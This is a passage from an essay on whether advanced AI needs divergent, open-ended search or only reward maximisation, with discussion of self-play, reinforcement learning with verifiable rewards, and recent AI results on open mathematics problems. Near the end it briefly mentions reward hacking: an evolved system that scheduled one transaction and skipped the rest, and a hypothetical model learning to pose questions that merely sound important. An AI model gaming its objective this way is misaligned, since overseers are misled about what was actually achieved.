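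But that "one stepping stone" includes many intermediate steps. When the American bomb effort began in earnest, nobody had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction or separated uranium on an industrial scale. In 1944 the designers found that their simplest design wouldn't work with plutonium from reactors, so they had to develop another, in which explosives squeeze the metal inwards. The Moon programme similarly needed far larger rockets and a way for two spacecraft to meet and dock in orbit. The people in charge worked out these steps from what the goal required, and then funded them.

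Spaceflight also fits poorly with the claim about prerequisites, because some of the central stepping stones to the Moon came from people who already had space travel in mind. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out the theory of rocket travel into space in 1903, and Robert Goddard had written about sending a rocket to the Moon before he flew the first liquid-fuelled one in 1926. Armies later paid for most of the development because they wanted missiles, so the motives were mixed.

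The reply about one stepping stone again needs a measure of ambition fixed in advance, since anyone can decide afterwards how many steps away a goal was. The book doesn't supply such a measure. It treats ambitious problems as those more than one stepping stone from a solution, and says that any problem without deception is trivial because the stones would be obvious. The claim that objectives fail on ambitious problems therefore follows largely from these definitions.

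The claim becomes testable again if people measure the distance to a goal before they know the outcome. For a publicly named goal, engineers could make a dated list of the things it needs that nobody has yet demonstrated. Others could later record whether the goal succeeded, how closely the route followed the plan, and which of the missing parts came from work aimed at something else. In 2008, for example, the US National Academy of Engineering published 14 grand challenges, including economical solar power and energy from fusion. Solar power has since become cheap, largely through steady improvement of a known device, while no fusion plant yet supplies electricity. Two cases are too few to test the claim, but if goals with five or ten missing parts often succeeded by roughly the planned route, the middle claim would be false as a general rule. If they succeeded mainly when the missing parts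 turned up in unrelated work, Stanley and Lehman would have evidence that doesn't depend on picking out successes in hindsight.

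## Whether advanced intelligence needs divergent search

History can't show what a superhuman machine would need, because no such machine has existed. Hughes and colleagues try to work it out mostly by reasoning from definitions. Their paper doesn't number its steps, but the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.
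2. Such a system keeps producing things that are new to people and that people can learn from, so it is open-ended.
3. A model that learns from a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for an observer who can learn what the dataset contains.
4. Nobody is likely to collect, in advance, a dataset that would teach a model to be open-ended.
5. More data and larger models therefore won't be enough. A superhuman system has to produce its own data by proposing ideas and testing them against some source of evidence.

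### Which steps are definitions and which are forecasts

A superhuman system isn't necessarily open-ended. A machine could diagnose illnesses, translate and drive better than anyone without discovering anything. If discovery is one of its tasks, the machine has to produce things that are new to people, but people might not be able to learn from them. Hughes and colleagues say that a system whose products became too complex to understand would no longer be open-ended for human observers, so a superhuman intelligence could fail to meet their definition because it had gone too far beyond us. They think nobody should try to build such a system, so this step of their argument is partly a recommendation about which machines to build.

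The claim about fixed datasets follows from the definition only for an observer who can learn everything the dataset contains. No person can do that with text from the whole internet. Hughes and colleagues also allow for two exceptions. Companies retrain their models on new data, so the dataset isn't fixed. A model also responds to whatever is in its prompt, so it could in principle keep combining ideas in new ways if something outside the model checked the results.

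Outside checking is easy to arrange in mathematics. Suppose one in a million of a model's attempted proofs is valid and a program can identify it. An observer who knew exactly how the model writes could predict a typical attempt, but couldn't predict the valid proof without doing much the same search. A model that had stopped learning could therefore keep surprising people as long as they gave it new problems within its reach and enough computing time.

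Whether someone could collect a dataset that teaches open-endedness is an empirical question. Hughes and colleagues claim only that it would be inefficient. People seldom keep a full record of how an idea developed, and to surprise an observer, a system has to adapt to what that observer has already seen.

Hughes and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that models would soon stop improving through scale alone if they learned only from passively collected data. Nobody has tested this cleanly, because developers changed how they train models. *ELITEREPLAY* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) describes *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* as a standard technique for models that have already learned from text. The model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. Such a model learns from its own attempts, as Hughes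 and colleagues recommended, but it learns to score well on problems that somebody else set. A system can therefore produce its own data without divergent search.

### Surprises that nobody can put a number on

In 2025 Joel Lehman and colleagues gave a different reason for thinking that something is missing from reinforcement learning. The field usually describes the world as a *Markov decision process*, a set of situations and actions in which each action brings some reward and leads to the next situation with a fixed probability. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

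$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. An average like this makes sense only if the possible situations have probabilities, even if the agent has to learn them from experience. Economists call uncertainty that nobody can quantify *Knightian uncertainty*. Lehman and colleagues argue that the formalism leaves it out, while evolution has always had to cope with it.

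One of their examples is a self-driving car trained only in the United States. They think it would be very ambitious to expect it to drive in Britain without further training, though people do this on holiday. They also point to invasive species, which thrive in places their ancestors never encountered. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) develops the argument and describes two processes that drive adaptation. Optimisation toward a score deals with "known unknowns", while novelty search produces solutions, and even goals, that nobody had included in the problem statement. A population that has developed many ways of living is more likely to have one that survives an unforeseen change.

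The comparison makes evolution look more successful than it is, because we mostly see the survivors. Most species that ever lived are extinct, and most species that people carry to a new continent don't become invasive. The holiday driver is also a doubtful example, since humans didn't evolve to drive on roads. The driver copes by understanding traffic and remembering to keep left, and a system trained on reward might be able to acquire the same knowledge.

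The formalism may also be easier to extend than the argument suggests. *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns* (2025) extends it to an agent whose awareness of its world can grow when something surprises it. The paper proves a limit on how much reward the agent loses while learning, competitive with the limits for methods that never meet such surprises. This helps an agent learn from a surprise if it survives the first encounter, but a varied population is still useful when it might not.

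### Reward as a sufficient driver

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed nearly the opposite, hypothesising that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence, including perception, knowledge, language and social skill. One of their examples is a squirrel that acts to get as much food as possible. In a bare cage, a single behaviour might be enough, but in a forest the squirrel has to recognise nuts, remember where it buried them and keep rivals from finding them. On this view, discovery is a by-product of pursuing one simple goal in a complex enough environment.

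Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, replies that reward maximisation can't explain many of these abilities. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that a single number can't represent everything that matters, but this gives little support to divergent search, because adding objectives doesn't make a search divergent.

Deception is a more relevant problem. An agent rewarded for being close to the goal in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze could easily get stuck in a dead end. Silver and colleagues could answer that an agent that really maximised its reward over time wouldn't stay there. That is true, but it doesn't explain how the agent would find the way out. Go-Explore, for example, kept an archive of places it had visited and explored onward from them in order to score more points. A system can therefore use divergent search to maximise reward.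 The two accounts conflict only if a good enough reward makes it unnecessary to keep anything because it is different.

Self-play is the best evidence that advanced skill can develop without divergent search. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, starting from random moves. Random noise kept it trying different moves, but it was rewarded only for the result of the game, not for novelty.

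Self-play also combines a fixed objective with a changing standard. The objective is always to win, but a strategy that beats last week's version of the program may lose to this week's, so what counts as good play depends on what the program has already found. The standard in novelty search also depends on earlier finds, but novelty search keeps candidates because they are new rather than because they win.

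A program that learns by playing only against its most recent version can go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, it can learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock to beat scissors, beating its previous version each time without improving overall. AlphaStar, DeepMind's 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II, avoided such cycles by training against a league that contained earlier versions of itself and opponents trained to exploit its weaknesses. The league was an archive of varied strategies, although its purpose was to produce a better player.

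Hughes and colleagues regard self-play as open-ended but narrow. The rules of a game keep the search manageable, and people find the results interesting largely because people invented the game. They think such self-play alone can't produce a scientific discovery that combines ideas from distant fields.

Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation and has hired several people who worked on AlphaStar, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026). Investors are also funding the approach that relies on open-ended algorithms, for which Recursive has raised $650 million.

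### Open problems with checkable proofs

Mathematics suits training by reward because a program can often check an answer. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* gives this as one reason AI progressed from grade-school arithmetic to open research problems in about five years.

But early claims of discovery were unreliable. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had only found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of Erdős's problems, didn't know about.

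Bloom later helped design a more careful test, described in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). He chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 open ones on his site. The test states them as 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check a proof. Five models each got one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, up to 72 hours and no human guidance. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none.

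Adamczewski and Bloom also gave Astra extra attempts, some with larger budgets. In total it resolved five of the 68, and all the attempts together cost more than $220,000. One of the five dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, but so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that in any such set of $n$ numbers, the largest is at least some fixed fraction of $2^n$. The best known construction had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that no fixed fraction works. For every $\varepsilon>0$, there are such sets whose numbers are all at most

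$$\varepsilon\cdot 2^n.$$

Erdős had stated the goal 95 years earlier, and Astra reached it by working on it directly. This result is one case against the middle claim, although the proof may depend on tools that mathematicians developed for other purposes.

On October 6, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model, consisting of 722 manuscripts grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results the company judged significant enough. If each family answered one problem, the model would have produced publishable results for about 9% of the problems, but a family may not correspond to one problem or to a complete solution.

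OpenAI disclosed that most of the results came from one fixed procedure, which on average used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* adds, citing Scientific American, that a single agent answering a single prompt produced nearly all of them. The search therefore seems unlikely to have used an evolving population of the kind AlphaEvolve uses. The agent may still have tried and dropped many approaches while thinking, but this is hard to check because OpenAI published only shortened summaries of its reasoning, for ten families of results.

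The company also kept the prompts private, so nobody outside it can tell how much guidance they contained. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians, which the company had consulted, had urged AI companies to disclose the prompts, the model and the computing used.

Mathematicians have so far verified only part of the collection. On October 7, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. An OpenAI representative told Retraction Watch that the company released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Even when a proof passes the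 Lean check, a mathematician must confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted about ten results that OpenAI released in August.

Bloom's list is a better check on importance because he chose the problems before OpenAI's October release. By October 29, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) had recorded solutions to 17 of the 68 problems, many of them from that release. The count shows that models can now solve a substantial number of problems that an expert picked in advance as important and hard, but it isn't a success rate, and it doesn't show how many attempts anyone made or what they cost.

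Some of the proofs are hard to learn from. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found that one of his favourite problems had been solved but couldn't make sense of the paper. A correct proof that no expert can follow is new but not learnable, so it doesn't yet meet Hughes and colleagues' definition. People can make such proofs easier to follow. For example, Bloom reworked Astra's disproof of the 1931 conjecture in terms of lattices (regular grids of points), which he found a more natural way to understand it.

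OpenAI's best-known result used a different kind of search. In September it announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 agents worked on the proof under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians, and that it passed a check in Lean. The agents used an approach called forcing, which Scientific American attributes to the mathematicians Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his progress with Levent Alpöge and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this.

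Before the announcement, mathematicians already saw a breakdown in the related Euler equations as a step toward Navier–Stokes. Because people had already identified this stepping stone, and it resembled the goal, the case is weaker evidence of what the agents could have done by themselves. Scientific American also quotes experts who say that two of OpenAI's August results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, so counting solved problems can overstate how much a model discovered.

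If OpenAI trained its model largely on problems with checkable answers, as seems likely, these results are the strongest evidence yet for Silver and colleagues' account. They also weaken the argument that a model must keep learning to keep making discoveries, since one procedure produced hundreds of results. They are weaker evidence about whether discovery can go on indefinitely, because people supplied the problems and could replace the model with a better one when it stopped making progress.

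### What training by reward may remove

A model can become more reliable while losing solutions it could previously find. Researchers measure this with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Suppose an untrained model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After training, it always solves one and never solves the other. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 50%, but its pass@128 has fallen from 99.9% to 50%. The trained model is better when only one attempt is possible, but the untrained one is better when a program can pick out the correct answer from 128 attempts.

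Moussa and colleagues cite 2025 work by Yue and others that found a loss of this kind in mathematics, and they observed the same kind of loss in a different task. They trained a small model to answer 5,000 questions about databases by writing SQL queries. A strategy here means the structure of a query. For example, one query might join two tables, while another filters one table by the results of a search in the other. The standard training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones.

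| Model | Correct in one attempt | Correct at least once in 128 attempts | Original strategies kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.3% | 73.6% | – |
| GRPO and two variants | 52–56% | 68–69% | 34–39% |
| MaxRL, which gives hard questions more weight | 52–56% | 73.7% | 34–39% |
| EliteReplay | 52–56% | 74.8% | 62% |

EliteReplay is Moussa and colleagues' remedy. Before the training starts, MAP-Elites builds an archive for each of 1,000 questions. The untrained model writes the candidates, a program checks them, and each cell keeps one correct query of its kind, preferring shorter ones. A second language model proposes kinds of solution to look for, including some that didn't appear in the first samples. This search more than doubled the number of filled cells. During training, the model continues to practise on the archived queries:

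$$L=(1-\mu)\,L_{\text{GRPO}}+\mu\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

The second term penalises the model for making archived queries unlikely, but $\mu$ is only 0.05, so training still mostly optimises for correct answers. In 128 attempts, the resulting model averaged 9.1 different correct strategies per question, compared with 6.2 for MaxRL, though both solved nearly the same share of questions. It therefore seems possible to keep variety without losing reliability.

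The method is better at preserving variety than at creating it, because the archive stops growing once training begins and contains only queries that the untrained model could write with some prompting. It also loses some variety. On questions with two valid readings, the untrained model covered both in 37.0% of cases when it had 128 attempts, compared with 27.0% for EliteReplay and 14.2% for the next best trained model. All these results come from one small model, and most concern database queries.

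Other evidence suggests that training by reward needn't reduce the range of problems a model can solve. A model trained with MaxRL solved as many questions in 128 attempts as the untrained model did, without an archive. In 2025, Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported in *ProRL* that longer training on a wider range of tasks produced a model that could solve some problems its starting model never solved, however many attempts it had. Comparisons that allow many attempts can also unfairly favour the untrained model, because a wrong method may reach the right final answer by luck. Lean proofs mostly avoid this problem, since every step has to be valid.

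Astra also sometimes took different approaches to the same problem. It resolved one of Bloom's problems in all six attempts and another in all four attempts. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that each set of solutions contains three distinct arguments, though they caution that such judgements are subjective. The two disproofs of the 1931 conjecture, however, seem essentially the same.

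Loss of variety within one model would matter less if different models lost different things, but *Artificial Hivemind* (Liwei Jiang and colleagues, 2025) found that models from different developers gave strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, such as creative writing. Using different models helped more with the programs that fought in simulated computer memory, where four different models filled much more of the archive than four copies of one model. Models that produce similar creative writing may still write different code.

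### Solving a problem and finding one

In most of these mathematical tests, people chose the problems that the model tried to solve. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark doesn't measure the ability to find problems, which was a large part of Erdős's reputation. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out what the key intermediate results should be than to prove them.

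A well-chosen question can contribute a lot to a discovery, as events after OpenAI's August release show. According to thezvi's commentary, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two models that were already available, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, also proved one of the ten results once people knew to ask for it. Part of the obstacle had been that nobody had asked them the right question. However, a later attempt has an advantage, because knowing that a proof exists makes it sensible to keep looking.

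The distinction isn't absolute, because solving a hard problem usually involves posing smaller ones. To disprove another of Erdős's conjectures, about networks of points and lines, Astra built a sequence of simpler and simpler networks and showed how to carry a colouring from each one back to the one before. Nobody gave it those intermediate problems. But Astra could judge them by whether they helped with the conjecture, so they were stepping stones in a search that had a target from the start.

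A system that chose its own research problems would have no such target. Lean can check whether a proof is valid, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. A developer could reward a model for posing questions that mathematicians rate highly, but that would make finding problems another objective. The model might then learn to write questions that sound important, much as AdaEvolve learned to schedule one transaction and skip the rest.

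Waiting to see which questions lead to good mathematics would give a more reliable reward, but it could take decades. Until then, a system would have reason to keep pursuing many different questions, including some that look unpromising, and to use the answers to ask new ones. Divergent search has its clearest role in choosing questions, which is also the part of research that the recent mathematical results test least.
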